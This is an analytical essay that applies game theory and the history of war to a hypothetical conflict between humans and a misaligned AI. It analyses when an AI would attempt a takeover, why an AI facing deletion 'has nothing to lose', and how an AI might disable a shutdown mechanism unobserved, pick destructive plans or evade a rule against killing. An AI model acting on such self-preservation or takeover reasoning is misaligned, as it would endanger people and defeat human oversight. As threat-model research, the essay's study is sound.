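In a later essay, Carlsmith uses the example of an employee who could hack her company's payment system. She has about an even chance of getting away with $10 million, but she would have to go on the run. If failure left her with nothing and she cared only about her average payoff in money, she would try it unless her job was worth more than $5 million to her. Most people whose jobs are worth far less to them don't rob their employers. Some think stealing is wrong, some don't want to live under a false name, and some would hate prison much more than they would enjoy being rich. An AI might have counterparts to all of these reasons or to none.

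Arguments that AI systems will try to take over often leave out this comparison. The reasoning is that power is useful for almost any goal, so almost any AI would seize it. Carlsmith thinks this works only if the AI could take over very easily and in many different ways. It could then ignore the possibility of failure, and if it had an inhibition about one method, it could choose another. A slight preference for being in charge would be enough to motivate a takeover in that case, but not if the AI could easily fail or had only one or two ways to succeed.

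I find no obvious gap in that reasoning.

 It does leave open how much a real chance of failure would put an AI off, which depends on the AI's attitude to risk.

### What difference risk aversion makes

Suppose an AI would get the whole prize if it tried to win and succeeded, nothing if it tried and failed, and 1 per cent for certain if it held back. If its utility is linear, so that twice as much is always twice as good, it should try whenever its chance of success is above 1 per cent.

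A risk-averse AI would need better odds. If its utility is the square root of what it gets, it needs four times as much to be twice as well off. The sure 1 per cent is then worth √0.01 = 0.1 to it, so it will try only if its chance is above 10 per cent. With tenth-root utility it would need 1,024 times as much to be twice as well off, and its threshold is about 63 per cent. The same calculation for other alternatives gives these thresholds:

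| Peaceful alternative, as a share of the prize | Linear utility | Square-root utility | Tenth-root utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| One half | 50% | 71% | 93% |
| One tenth | 10% | 32% | 79% |
| One hundredth | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| One millionth | 0.0001% | 0.1% | 25% |
| Nothing | any chance | any chance | any chance |

Moving down the table can represent either a worse peaceful alternative or a bigger prize. If the prize became 10,000 times larger and the alternative stayed the same, an alternative worth a hundredth of the prize would now be worth a millionth of it. Even the AI with tenth-root utility would then try with a one in four chance of success. Risk aversion of this kind weakens the effect of a very large prize but does not remove it. An AI whose utility levelled off would be much safer. If the peaceful alternative already gave it 99 per cent of the satisfaction it could ever have,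 and failure gave it none, it would need a better than 99 per cent chance of success to try, however large the prize.

Any one AI may also get only part of an enormous prize. Carlsmith points out that an AI that needs help from other AIs with different goals would probably have to share power with them. If ten systems would split the prize equally, and each could get 1 per cent of the whole prize by holding back, the threshold probability of success rises from 1 to 10 per cent for linear utility and from 10 to 32 per cent for square-root utility.

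Risk aversion also makes settlements easier to reach. In the even contest where war would destroy a fifth of the prize, two parties with linear utility would each insist on at least 0.4, so they could agree only on splits between 0.4 and 0.6. If both have square-root utility, each values war the same as a sure 0.2, so they could agree on any split between 0.2 and 0.8, a range three times as wide. A risk-averse party may get a worse deal, though, since an opponent who knows it would settle for 0.2 has little reason to offer 0.4.

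Nobody knows which row or column of the table would describe a real AI. The utility functions are illustrations, and an AI might not have a stable attitude to risk. But the calculation does show that knowing an AI is misaligned and has a 20 per cent chance of success isn't enough to predict what it would do.

### Nothing left to lose

If the developers are about to delete the AI, and deletion is as bad for it as a failed takeover, then the top of the fraction is zero. The AI has nothing to lose by trying, so it should attempt a takeover at any chance of success, whatever its attitude to risk. Experimenters have put current models in a similar situation by threatening to replace them.

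As the bottom of the table shows, an AI with tenth-root utility would gamble on a one-in-a-billion chance if its alternative were nothing, but would want a one-in-four chance if its alternative were a millionth of the prize. Proposals to offer AI systems a better peaceful alternative are appealing because even a tiny offer could make a sufficiently risk-averse AI much less willing to gamble, though it would have almost no effect on an AI with linear utility.

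Failure can also be worse than deletion. If an attempted takeover would lead people to scrap every other system that shared the AI's goals, the AI would still have something to lose, and its threshold would rise above zero again. Conversely, a failed attempt that nobody noticed might leave the AI with nine tenths of the value of its peaceful alternative. With linear utility, its threshold in the original example would then fall from 1 per cent to about 0.1 per cent. An AI that expects a failed attempt to go unnoticed therefore has less reason for restraint, even if its chance of success is tiny.

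The same inequality applies to humans. Suppose people could go to war against a dangerous AI. Winning would leave them with a damaged world worth 70 per cent of the present one, and losing would mean extinction. If they did nothing, the AI might leave them alone or kill everybody.

If people put the risk of extinction from doing nothing at 10 per cent, holding back is worth 0.9 to them, more than a certain victory. If they put the risk at 50 per cent, they should fight if their chance of winning is above 71 per cent. If they put it at 90 per cent, a 14 per cent chance is enough. Only people's beliefs about the AI differ between these cases. A false belief that extinction was near would therefore seem to them to justify emergency measures as much as a true one.

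Humans and AI systems could each make the other more desperate. People who feared extinction would prepare to delete AI systems, and those systems would then have less to lose. Any resistance would seem to confirm people's fear. This resembles Kokko and colleagues' point that an owner who would become a desperado if it lost will fight as hard as one.

Desperation still doesn't remove the range of deals that both sides would prefer to fighting. The inequality holds the peaceful alternative fixed, but the other side could often improve it by making an offer that both sides believed.

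### Would an AI reason like this?

Maynard Smith thought game theory was in one way easier to apply to animals than to people. Money, injury and death are hard to compare on a single scale for a person, but everything that happens to an animal can be measured by its effect on reproductive success. Animals that misjudge when a gain is worth the risk of injury or death leave fewer descendants. AI systems, by contrast, have no history of life-and-death contests, and developers choose what their training rewards.

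An AI could have conflicting motives. Carlsmith imagines somebody who wants to spend the week with their family and also to make one paperclip. Taking over the world would let them check repeatedly that the paperclip existed, but it would mean a month away from home. They would very likely stay home. An AI might also never consider a takeover, just as a person fetching coffee doesn't.

Arguing about what most possible goals would favour doesn't help much either, because developers don't pick goals at random. Carlsmith credits Ben Garfinkel with the reply that most arrangements of car parts don't make a working car, but that is no reason to think a given car won't work. Carlsmith says it is an open empirical question whether developers can shape goals precisely enough.

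The model may suit an AI better than a beetle in one respect, because a highly capable AI could estimate its chances and compare its options, whereas an animal follows instincts that worked for its ancestors. The inequality is less useful for predicting a system that reacts to its immediate situation without careful planning.

The assumption that deletion is worth zero to an AI is more doubtful. Cronin and Monnin studied a case in which animals facing certain death usually don't fight. When a colony of the ant *Aphaenogaster senilis* loses its queen, it raises a few replacements, who are full sisters. The first-born usually inherits the colony, and the workers kill the others. A later queen has almost no other chance to breed, so she should have little to lose by fighting. But she usually gives in, even when experimenters have removed one of the first-born's mandibles to keep her from biting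 properly.

Cronin and Monnin's explanation is that the later queen does have something to lose. If she gives in, her sister will pass on many of the same genes, but if they fight, both may die. For two equally good fighters, giving in is better if the chance that both would die is above (1 − r)/(1 + r), which is one in seven for full sisters. This is a model and has not been demonstrated, and they accept that the workers may be manipulating her. Kinship also does not always produce restraint. In the parasitic wasp studied in *Lethal Male Combat of Anastatus japonicus*, it had no effect on the outcome of fights between males.

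An AI that cared about a goal and not about itself might be in the ant's position. Deletion would matter very little to it if its replacement would pursue nearly the same goal, but could be as bad as defeat if the replacement would work against that goal. In the ant model, two queens with identical genes never have a reason to fight, and copies of an AI with the same goal might likewise step aside for each other. However, a copy that didn't mind being deleted also wouldn't mind sacrificing itself in an attack that helped the others. Carlsmith also warns that each copy might selfishly want power for itself.

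### From fighting to extreme violence

A side that decides to fight must also decide how destructively to fight. In one version of the hawk-dove game, by Maynard Smith and Parker, each animal chooses how far it is willing to escalate. The fight escalates to the lower of the two levels, and if neither animal has been hurt by then, the one that was willing to go further wins.

In this game, animals should vary in how far they will go if an injury would harm them more than the prize would benefit them. The average risk of serious injury an animal accepts is then 1/(1 + C/V), where C is the harm from injury and V is the value of the prize. The average is 10 per cent if the harm is nine times the prize's value, and 25 per cent if it is three times. Once the prize's value exceeds the harm, every animal goes to the limit, where each has an even chance of serious injury. Higher stakes therefore make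 fights in this game more violent as well as more common.

But the animals in the game can win only by being willing to go further than their opponent. An AI might have several ways to win, and a more destructive one could spoil what it was fighting for. Carlsmith compares this to someone who would like to rule a peaceful, flourishing kingdom but can take it over only with nuclear weapons. They would end up with a wasteland, so they may not want to do it even if they have no objection to killing. An AI that depended on factories, power stations and data centres would have a similar reason to avoid destroying them. This protects people only to the extent that harming them would also damage something the AI wanted.

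Risk aversion makes an AI less likely to fight, but it can also make the AI choose a more destructive method if it does fight, provided that method is more likely to succeed. Suppose an AI has decided to act and can choose between two plans. A bloodless one has a 30 per cent chance of success and would leave the whole prize intact. A destructive one has a 50 per cent chance but would ruin half of the prize. The bloodless plan has the higher expected utility if the AI's utility is linear (0.3 against 0.25), but the destructive plan has the higher expected utility if it is square-root (about 0.35 against 0.3), because the AI then cares more about winning something than about how much it wins. The same would be true of people who cared about surviving and not much about what was left.

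Inhibitions could rule out the destructive plan altogether. An AI that strongly disliked killing might accept worse odds of success, or give up the attempt if every workable plan involved killing. How much this protects people depends on how the AI defines killing. An AI with many options might find a plan that kills people without meeting its definition, while one with few options would find it much harder to get around even a fairly crude rule against killing.

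## Why mistrust about the future leads to wars without limits

A peaceful alternative keeps a party from fighting only if that party expects it to last. Suppose humans and an AI agree on terms that both prefer to war. If the AI later becomes much stronger, it can demand new terms, and humans will have to accept them or fight from a weaker position. Humans who see this coming may decide to fight while they can still win. A war that a declining party starts before its rival grows stronger is called a preventive war. It results from a commitment problem, in which a deal that both sides prefer to war fails because one side can't convince the other that it will keep the deal later.

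Mistrust about the future can lead to war even when both sides know exactly how strong they are and how strong they will become.

### When it pays to attack now

Suppose humans and an AI have a prize of 1 to divide this year and another prize of 1 next year. A war this year would destroy a fifth of each prize, and the winner would take the rest. Humans would win with probability 0.8, so fighting now is worth 0.8 × 1.6 = 1.28 to them.

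If humans don't fight this year, the AI can offer them the whole of this year's prize, which is worth 1. By next year, their chance of winning will have fallen to 0.1, and fighting will be worth only 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. Suppose the AI makes the offer next year and concedes only what humans could get by fighting. Peace is then worth 1.08 to humans in total, which is less than fighting now is worth, so they attack even though the AI has offered them all it can today. If their chance fell only to 0.5, they would get 0.4 next year, peace would be worth 1.40, and they would have no reason to attack. Peace and fighting now are worth the same if next year's chance of winning is 0.35.

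The war is a waste for both sides. The AI can expect only 0.2 × 1.6 = 0.32 from it. If the AI could bind itself to leave humans 0.3 next year, humans would get 1.30 and the AI would get 0.70, more than twice what it expects from war. But next year the AI will be able to get 0.72 by fighting, so it will have no reason to keep the promise.

Much depends on who makes next year's offer. If humans made it, they could keep everything except the AI's 0.72, which leaves them 0.28. Peace would then be worth exactly as much to them as war. Powell derives a condition under which war breaks out whoever makes the offers. Let M(AI) and M(humans) be what each side can secure by fighting now, and M′(AI) what the AI will be able to secure by fighting in the next period. B is the total value of all present and future prizes, and δ (delta) is the value today of a prize of 1 in the next period. The sides can't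 avoid war if

δM′(AI) − M(AI) > B − [M(AI) + M(humans)].

The left side is the AI's gain in power over one period, and the right side is what humans and the AI together save by not fighting. In the example, with δ equal to 1, both equal 0.40, so the case lies exactly on the border. If humans' chance fell to 0.05 instead of 0.1, the left side would be 0.44 and no offer could prevent the war.

Peace is harder to keep over many years than a two-year example suggests. If there is a new prize every year and both sides care about distant years nearly as much as this one, a single generous year hardly compensates humans for a permanent loss of power. Powell shows that if war destroys a share d of the prize, war then follows whenever the declining side's chance of winning suddenly falls by more than d/(1 − d). If war destroys a fifth, the threshold is 25 percentage points, so even the fall from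 0.8 to 0.5 would lead to war. If war destroys half, no fall is large enough to cause war.

A first-strike advantage can have the same effect as a shift in power, because a side that keeps talking gives its opponent the chance to attack. Suppose attacking first raises a side's chance of winning by some amount and being attacked lowers it by the same amount. If war destroys a fifth of the prize, Powell's formula implies that no division is safe once that amount exceeds 12.5 percentage points. Surprise could easily matter that much between humans and an AI, since humans might be able to shut down an AI that had no warning, and an AI might be able to disable the shutdown mechanism if nobody was watching.

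A side that isn't declining may also be tempted to go to war if keeping the peace is expensive enough. Powell quotes a 1953 letter in which President Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely would drive the United States either to war or to some form of dictatorship. The United States never launched that war, but people who had to guard against a dangerous AI forever might reason as Eisenhower did.

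### Why these wars are hard to stop

In *Logics of War*, the political scientist Alex Weisiger (2013) asks why a few wars are so much worse than the rest. The median war between states lasts about four months. About 10 per cent of such wars are both intense and longer than a year, but they account for 86 per cent of all battle deaths in the past two centuries.

His explanation is that a war's cause affects how it can end. If two sides fight because they disagree about who is stronger, they learn from every battle, and heavy fighting settles the disagreement sooner. Leaders who fight for their own benefit against their people's interests find the war harder to justify as casualties mount. But if a side fights because it fears its rival's future strength, an indecisive battle does not reduce that fear, because the rival will still grow stronger. Stopping would not recover the losses so far,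 so if attacking made sense at the start, continuing usually does too.

A side that fears its rival's growth can't safely settle until it has removed the source of that growth, which may mean taking territory, disarming the rival or replacing its government. In 1914 Germany feared Russia's growing power and won a major victory at Tannenberg within weeks of the war's start. But the victory did little to reduce Russia's population or keep its army from recovering. Germany got the security it wanted only after years of further fighting, when Russia gave up Finland, Poland, Ukraine, Belarus and the Baltic states.

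Weisiger argues that nothing in the cause of a preventive war guarantees an early settlement, but he doesn't claim that every such war is long. The American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003 quickly defeated the Iraqi army. A preventive war can also end because the feared shift has happened, for instance if the country under attack acquires the nuclear weapons the attacker wanted to keep from it.

### What the record of past wars shows

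Weisiger tested this on 103 wars between states since Napoleon's time, each with at least 1,000 battle deaths. Because he couldn't measure leaders' fear of decline directly, he measured how much the balance of power between the two sides had changed in the ten years before the war, using an index of population, industry and military strength. He assumed that a large recent change would make leaders expect another, either because a trend would continue or because a country in temporary trouble would recover. The table gives his statistical models' predictions for wars that follow a small shift (the 10th percentile) and a large one (the 90th), with other factors held constant.

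| | Small shift before the war | Large shift before the war |
|---|---|---|
| Median length | Under two months | About six months |
| Wars longer than a year | About 6% | More than a third |
| Wars with more than 100,000 battle deaths | Under 1% | About 10% |
| Wars that end in conquest | Just over 5% | More than 50% |
| Wars in which a side uses a high-risk strategy of manoeuvre | About 5% | About 35% |

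The last two rows fit the proposed mechanism, not just the general idea that some wars are worse. Under that mechanism, a declining side with very large aims should take bigger military risks and refuse to settle. Weisiger also found that heavier fighting led to quicker settlements when the shift in power had been small but not when it had been large, although the statistical evidence for this difference is weak.

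He found no clear relationship between how evenly matched the sides were and how long or deadly their wars became. This is evidence that the prediction from animal contests, that fights between equals are the worst, does not apply to states. For humans and AI, how fast the balance of power is changing might matter more than the balance itself.

The evidence has limits. The measure misses some known cases, such as Britain's fear of Russia before the Crimean War, and gives high scores to other wars where nobody has found such a fear. The effect on length and deaths is statistically significant by the usual standard only when the analysis controls for other factors. All the cases are wars, so they can't show how often a shift in power leads to war. It doesn't always do so. Weisiger notes that Britain came to accept its decline relative to the United States, and he thinks acceptance is usually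 the sensible choice for a declining power that is confident its rival means no harm.

### The Paraguayan War

Paraguay, a small state between Brazil and Argentina, had survived by playing them off against each other. In the early 1860s the two began to cooperate. When Brazil intervened in neighbouring Uruguay with Argentine support, Paraguay's president, Francisco Solano López, took this as the first step towards dividing up Uruguay and Paraguay. He had the largest and best-equipped army in the region, but his neighbours could eventually build bigger ones. He attacked Brazil in 1864 and then Argentina.

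López's plan was less mad than it looks, because he expected a powerful Argentine provincial governor to join him, and the governor had apparently said he would. The governor didn't, so misjudgement as well as fear contributed to this war. When the allied armies entered Paraguay in 1866, López could no longer hope to prevent his country's decline, and he became more willing to negotiate.

Brazil refused to negotiate and fought on until its forces killed López in March 1870. By then, Paraguay had most likely lost more than half of its population. Argentina was much more open to talks, even though, on Weisiger's reading, it wanted to annex Paraguay and Brazil apparently didn't. He thinks this is because Argentine leaders understood what López was afraid of. Brazilian leaders knew they had no plans to annex Paraguay, so they took his fear for an excuse and concluded that he was aggressive by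 nature. They believed no treaty could protect Brazil from such an enemy, so they insisted on removing him.

Weisiger sees the same pattern in the Allied demand for Germany's unconditional surrender in the Second World War. If he is right, attacking a rival that has no hostile plans may be especially dangerous. If humans attacked a harmless AI out of fear, it could conclude that no agreement with them would ever be safe. Humans could conclude the same about an AI that attacked because it expected them to shut it down. An AI might avoid Brazil's mistake, since people have written at length about why they fear AI, but understanding the fear wouldn't by itself protect the AI from another attack.

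### Why AI could create the same problem

Goldstein thinks shifts in power between humans and AI could be larger and faster than any between states. AI systems improve fairly predictably as developers use more data and computing power. Some abilities have also appeared suddenly as models grew, and AI systems may increasingly speed up the development of their successors. A fast shift is more dangerous than a slow one because the declining side has less time to arm, find allies or negotiate.

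This is a good reason to expect a commitment problem, but better AI doesn't necessarily reduce humans' chance of winning a war. A jump in test scores might make little difference to who would win, and people could strengthen their own side with AI systems that remained loyal to them. The commitment problem depends on how quickly misaligned systems gain power relative to humans and their loyal systems combined.

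If humans started a preventive war, they might find it hard to know when they had won. Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor was limited because the source of the feared shift in power was in one place. An AI program can be copied, and others can repeat the research that produced it. Humans who wanted lasting security might therefore feel they had to destroy or control much of the world's advanced computing. An AI that wanted lasting security might try to ensure that humans could never shut it down or build a rival. Neither aim necessarily requires mass killing, but both are much larger than winning a single dispute.

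Some likely disputes are also about power. An AI might want the right to improve itself, and humans might want to keep an off-switch. Goldstein argues that compromise on such issues is unusually difficult. If humans allow some self-improvement, they will face a stronger AI in the next negotiation, and an AI that accepts an off-switch will be weaker in every later one.

He probably overstates the difficulty for self-improvement. Powell describes a later model by Fearon in which two states bargain over land that makes its owner stronger, so every concession leads to another demand. Even so, the states never fight as long as small pieces of land bring only small gains in power. The rising state asks for a little at a time, and each demand is just small enough that the other state prefers giving way to fighting. War becomes possible when one piece, such as a mountain pass, brings a sudden jump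 in power. In Powell's version, war destroys a fixed share of the prize. If that share is a fifth, war requires a fairly large jump of at least 25 percentage points.

Humans could perhaps allow self-improvement in small steps, for example by limiting how much computing power an AI uses for it. That would work only if small steps didn't produce sudden jumps in ability. An off-switch is harder to divide, because a switch the AI can disable is of very little use. But humans could keep a switch for some systems or facilities and not others.

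### A model of the off-switch dispute

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, asks when a self-interested AI would seize control to avoid being shut down. In his model, the AI earns a reward of 1 in every period it runs, and a reward one period later is worth δ times as much to it. Humans shut it down with probability q in each period, so cooperation is worth 1/(1 − δ(1 − q)) to the AI. The AI can instead take over immediately, which always succeeds. It then loses one period's reward and a further amount C, but can never be shut down, so a takeover is worth δ/(1 − δ) − C.

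For a patient AI with a discount factor δ of 0.99 and a 1 per cent risk of shutdown per period, cooperation is worth about 50 periods' reward and a takeover is worth 99 − C, where C is the reward it loses by taking over. It will take over if C is below about 49. With δ = 0.9 and a 10 per cent risk, it will take over only if C is below about 3.7. With δ = 0.5 and a 50 per cent risk, it won't take over even if C is zero, because it cares too little about the future.

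Saklakov then lets humans respond. They can trust the AI or try to shut it down first, while the AI can cooperate or fight. He gives most of the payoffs only in words:

| | AI cooperates | AI fights |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans trust** | Humans: high. AI: high | Humans: very low. AI: value of a takeover |
| **Humans strike first** | Humans: moderate. AI: zero | Humans: low. AI: low |

He concludes that peace is unstable unless taking over would leave the AI worse off. If the AI would gain, it will fight humans who trust it, and humans who know this will strike first. If it would be worse off, trust and cooperation can be an equilibrium, meaning neither side could do better by changing its choice alone.

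His table doesn't quite establish that conflict is the only equilibrium when the AI would gain from a takeover. The AI must also do better by fighting a shutdown than by accepting it, and the "low" payoff for fighting might be worse than the zero for accepting. If it is, the AI would give in to a human attack. But humans would rather trust an AI that was going to cooperate, and an AI they trusted would rather fight. No pair of definite choices is then stable, so each side would have to act unpredictably. If fighting a shutdown is better than accepting it, mutual attack remains a second equilibrium even when a takeover would leave the AI worse off, with each side attacking only because it expects the other to.

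The result also depends heavily on the assumption that a takeover always succeeds. If a failed takeover were worth nothing to the patient AI in the example, the AI would need a better than 51 per cent chance of success, even if trying were free. The model also leaves out bargaining, although the AI's only motive for a takeover in the model is the risk of shutdown. If that risk were zero, cooperation would be worth 100 to the patient AI and a free takeover only 99. With a takeover cost of 10, humans would have to reduce the risk to about 0.12 per cent per period to remove the motive.

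So the model allows a deal in which humans promise to almost never use the off-switch. But they want the switch because the AI might turn out to be dangerous, and an AI that knows this may not believe them. The commitment problem therefore applies to human promises as well as the AI's.

### Could the two sides make a deal that lasts?

The usual reply to arguments for preventive war is that the sides can bargain their way through a gradual shift in power. Suppose humans and an AI divide a prize every year indefinitely, and both value each year's prize 5 per cent less than the one before. War would destroy a fifth of each prize, and in peace humans get the best terms the AI would accept. If humans' chance of winning a war fell from 80 to 50 per cent in a single year, fighting now would be worth 12.8 times the first year's prize to them and peace 12.4 times, so they would attack. If it fell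 by ten points a year for three years, peace would be worth about 13.1 times the first year's prize, because humans could keep the whole prize for more years while their chance was falling, so they would not attack.

This works only if the shift is slow compared with how far ahead people look. If they valued each year only 1 per cent less than the one before, fighting would be worth 64 to them and the gradual decline about 61, so they would attack after all. People who care a great deal about future generations may therefore be harder to reassure.

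Slowing the shift down would help, and Goldstein proposes doing this with a cap on increases in AI capabilities. The cap would have to apply to every developer, including those with the most to gain from ignoring it, and people would need a reliable way to check that AI systems weren't improving in secret. An AI that wanted to improve itself might also see the cap as a reason to fight.

AI systems might be able to make credible promises that states can't. A rising state will claim to be peaceful whether or not it is, and nobody can inspect its future intentions. But the access that could help humans judge an AI's strength might also help them judge whether it would keep a promise. Humans could also try to train it to keep agreements even when it would gain by breaking them. In the two-year example, an AI that could prove it would leave humans 0.3 next year would more than double what it could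 expect to get. A misaligned AI might therefore want humans to be able to verify its promises.

That would require much more than a sincere AI. Humans would have to be able to tell a real commitment from a fake one, and Saklakov points out that calculating what a complex agent would do in every situation can be computationally infeasible. A narrower guarantee, such as giving humans physical control over something the AI needs, might be easier to check. The commitment would also have to survive retraining and self-improvement, and bind the AI's copies and successors.

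Humans would also need some way to bind themselves to their promises. An AI might agree to stay weak in return for a promise that nobody would delete it, but the next government or the company's next owner could break that promise, and by then the AI would be too weak to resist.

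## How wars are kept limited, and what those limits need

If humans and an AI went to war, each side would still have to choose how much violence to use. A side fighting a limited war seeks a better settlement and respects some bounds, while a side fighting a total war tries to incapacitate its opponent completely. Bitter enemies often keep their wars limited. In the Korean War, the United States didn't bomb China or use nuclear weapons, and the other side didn't attack American bases in Japan or bomb South Korea.

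The economist Thomas Schelling discusses these limits in his book *Arms and Influence*, which Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026) quotes at length. He adds that the fighting within the limits was comparable to the campaigns of both world wars. A limited war can therefore still be extremely violent, although a total war between the same enemies would be worse.

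### When it pays to hold back

Goldstein treats the choice between limited and total war as a coordination problem and illustrates it with invented payoffs. The table shows one side's payoffs, and the other side's follow the same pattern.

| | Opponent fights a limited war | Opponent fights a total war |
|---|---|---|
| **Fight a limited war** | 0.4 | 0 |
| **Fight a total war** | 0.3 | 0.1 |

If both sides keep the war limited, a side that switched to total war would see its payoff drop from 0.4 to 0.3. If both fight a total war, a side that switched to restraint would see its payoff drop from 0.1 to 0. Neither side gains by switching alone, so both outcomes are equilibria, although both sides prefer the limited war. Game theorists call this a stag hunt.

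Suppose a side thinks its opponent will stay limited with probability q. Staying limited is then worth 0.4q to it, and total war is worth 0.3q + 0.1(1 − q). Restraint is better only if q is above 0.5. Each side knows the other is making the same calculation. An AI that believed humans were expecting an all-out attack would expect them to launch one first, so it might attack even though neither side wanted a total war.

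The threshold of 50 per cent depends on the payoffs. If attacking a restrained opponent were worth 0.38 instead of 0.3, a side would have to be 83 per cent sure of its opponent's restraint. If it were worth more than 0.4, even certainty wouldn't be enough, and only the fear of later retaliation could keep the war limited. If a total war fought by both sides were worth only 0.02, the threshold would fall to about 17 per cent, because a side would gain little by joining in.

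Humans and an AI might also have different payoffs. If an AI expected to fare well in a total war, so that one was worth 0.3 to it, it would hold back only if it was more than 75 per cent sure that humans would too. Humans who knew this would have less reason to trust its restraint, even if their own threshold was still 50 per cent.

### Lines that both sides can see

Enemies rarely have the time or trust to negotiate detailed rules for a war, so they often rely on a focal point, a conspicuous line or rule they can converge on without negotiating.

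In *Bargaining, Communication, Limited War*, Schelling (1980) describes an informal experiment in which people imagined commanding one of two armies on a map with several roads and one river. Each commander wanted as much land as possible but wanted to avoid a battle. Without talking to each other, they each had to choose a line for their troops to occupy, and the armies would fight if the lines overlapped or left much space between them. Twenty-eight people drew their line exactly along the river. The other 15 drew 14 different lines, and of the 56 possible pairings among them, only one would have avoided a battle. Roads might have worked too, but there was more than one to choose from.

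A focal point doesn't have to be fair. In another of Schelling's games, two players each chose heads or tails. If both chose heads, the first player got $3 and the second got $2. If both chose tails, the amounts were reversed, and if they chose differently, they got nothing. Fifteen of the 22 people in the second position chose heads, apparently because they expected the other player to choose it, even though matching on tails would have paid them more.

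Schelling argues that limits in war work in the same way, so they usually depend on differences in kind rather than amount. "No gas" is a clear rule, but "some gas" leaves open how much, where and against whom, and two enemies are unlikely to guess the same answers. "No nuclear weapons" is clear for the same reason, even though a small nuclear weapon may do no more damage than a large raid with ordinary bombs. In the Korean War, the Yalu River was especially conspicuous as a limit because it was also a national border.

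A clear line also lets a side make a concession without seeming to collapse. An enemy can expect retreating troops to make a stand at a river, but if the troops retreat a mile past it, they may look as if they will keep going. Similarly, an advancing army that stops at the river shows that its demands have a limit.

Precedent strengthens these limits. Schelling thinks that if the United States had used nuclear weapons in Korea, everyone would have been more likely to expect them in later wars. In 1964, President Johnson said that no nation had used nuclear weapons for nineteen years and that using them now would be a grave political decision. Schelling comments that the nineteen years were part of what made the decision grave.

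### Answering in kind

A conspicuous limit can still fail if one side would gain by breaking it. In a passage that Goldstein quotes, Schelling asks whether the other side can respond to a breach in kind, or whether that response is unavailable or meaningless to it. A limit holds best when both sides can break it and each would suffer if the other did.

The European powers signed a protocol against gas in 1925. Schelling thinks it restrained them in the Second World War because it gave them a rule that each could keep as long as the other did, not because they had signed it. Similarly, he says an army has a reason apart from decency to keep its captives alive and well, because the enemy holds captives too. In 1962 Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, applied this reasoning to nuclear war. He proposed aiming at military forces and sparing cities, to give an opponent the strongest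 possible incentive to spare American cities.

A commenter on Isegoria doubts the story about gas, arguing that commanders had little use for it because gas shells worked only in certain conditions, while ordinary explosive shells were nearly always useful. If so, the ban on gas lasted partly because armies gave up little by keeping it, and a ban on a decisive weapon would be a harder test of restraint.

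The ability to retaliate in kind doesn't guarantee restraint either. Schelling cites the ninth-century wars between the Byzantines and their Muslim neighbours. Both sides retaliated repeatedly, and their armies often ravaged each other's territory without trying to defend their own.

Limits are also fragile when a side is losing. China entered the Korean War mainly to stop American forces from conquering all of Korea, not because they had broken some rule. Schelling notes that for a limit to survive, one or both sides may have to accept a limited defeat. That is much easier for a country fighting over somebody else's territory than for one fighting for its existence.

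### What would be missing between humans and AI

Goldstein argues that most of these limits depend on similarities between human enemies that humans and AI systems wouldn't share.

Both sides in a human war have civilians, so each can spare the other's in return for the same treatment. An AI system that can do almost any job could also fight, so there may be no clear class of AI civilians for humans to spare. If humans have nothing comparable to offer, an AI gains nothing in return for sparing human civilians. Armies also sometimes avoid destroying farms and homes to protect their own, but AI systems may have no homeland to protect.

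Geography makes this worse, because data centres inside cities would be hard to attack without killing the people around them. Goldstein also points out that armies usually weaken as they get further from home, which helps keep peace between distant countries. Software can operate far away without the same loss of strength, so there may be no distance at which the two sides would leave each other alone.

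The distinctions between weapons may not carry over to a conflict with AI either. Biological weapons harm people but not software, so humans couldn't deter an AI from using them by threatening to respond in kind. Humans fear nuclear weapons far more than ordinary bombs, but an AI spread across many computers might consider them just another way to lose hardware.

A war between humans and AI would also have no Geneva Convention and perhaps no prisoners to exchange. Even tit for tat, treating opponents as they have treated you, requires a way to judge which acts are equivalent. Goldstein concludes that without these symmetries, such a war "may move inescapably towards total war."

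*Thomas Schelling and War as Bargaining and Coercion* raises a related objection to Schelling's account: even in human wars, bargaining presupposes a shared process for reaching agreements. Washington and Hanoi may not have had one, and people are even less likely to share one with a new kind of mind. One reader of Goldstein's online introduction goes further and compares a dangerous AI to a hurricane or an asteroid, with which nobody can negotiate. That comparison seems wrong for an AI that can anticipate what people will do, but it would fit one that ignored threats and offers while pursuing its goal.

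### Could they find other limits?

Goldstein's argument is strongest if AI systems are unfamiliar with human culture. But an AI trained on human writing, including the laws of war and discussions of Schelling, would probably know which lines people regard as important, and people would know that it knew. Schelling says focal points depend on who the parties are and what they know about each other, and by that standard an AI might be less foreign than many past enemies.

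Knowing a convention doesn't give an AI a reason to respect it, though. An AI could understand why people spare hospitals and still see this only as a weakness to exploit. Shared knowledge helps the two sides find a limit when both want one, as in the stag hunt, but it does little if one side prefers total war whatever the other does.

AI systems would also have things that humans could choose not to attack. They would need data centres, power stations and chip factories, and might care about running copies or irreplaceable stored information. Humans could threaten to attack these if AI systems attacked cities. The two sides don't have to spare the same kinds of things, as long as each understands what the other values. But an AI with good backups might hardly mind losing a copy, while a person's death is permanent. Humans would have to find out what the AI couldn't easily replace, and the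 AI would have a strong reason to hide it.

Data centres inside cities may protect people as well as endanger them. An AI that destroyed the surrounding city might lose the power, cooling and repair workers it depends on. Each side would then have a reason to leave the area alone, at least until the AI could do without that site.

Humans and AI systems could also talk. Much of Schelling's argument concerns enemies who can communicate only through their actions, whereas an AI could make detailed proposals in any language within seconds. This would help, but a promise of restraint wouldn't settle the matter. In Goldstein's table, a side planning total war gets 0.3 if its opponent holds back and only 0.1 if it doesn't, so it would promise restraint too. The promise is still partly believable, because a side that expected its opponent to trust it and hold back would do better by keeping its word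 (0.4 rather than 0.3). But it might doubt that its opponent would hold back.

Schelling also found that focal points matter even when people can talk, because they still have to settle on one of many possible compromises. In one of his games, a mediator suggested how the owner and the finder of some lost money should divide it. All 15 players wrote down the suggested split, although nothing obliged them to. In another, one player proposed a letter before the organiser banned communication, and eight of the nine people in the other role chose it. A proposal can therefore help people coordinate even if nobody has accepted it. Humans could publish simple rules for a war with AI long before one began, and an AI trained on human writing would probably have read them.

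Talking takes time, however. Schelling thought that if nuclear powers could destroy only one city a week, or even one an hour, no responsible leader could ignore the chance to stop before every city was destroyed. A war fought at the speed of AI decisions would leave much less time to recognise a limit. Schelling also recommended settling in advance who would send and receive messages, on what authority, and who would replace them if they were killed. It is hard to see who would do this for a loose collection of AI systems. If one system broke a limit, humans might not be able to tell that the others had kept to it.

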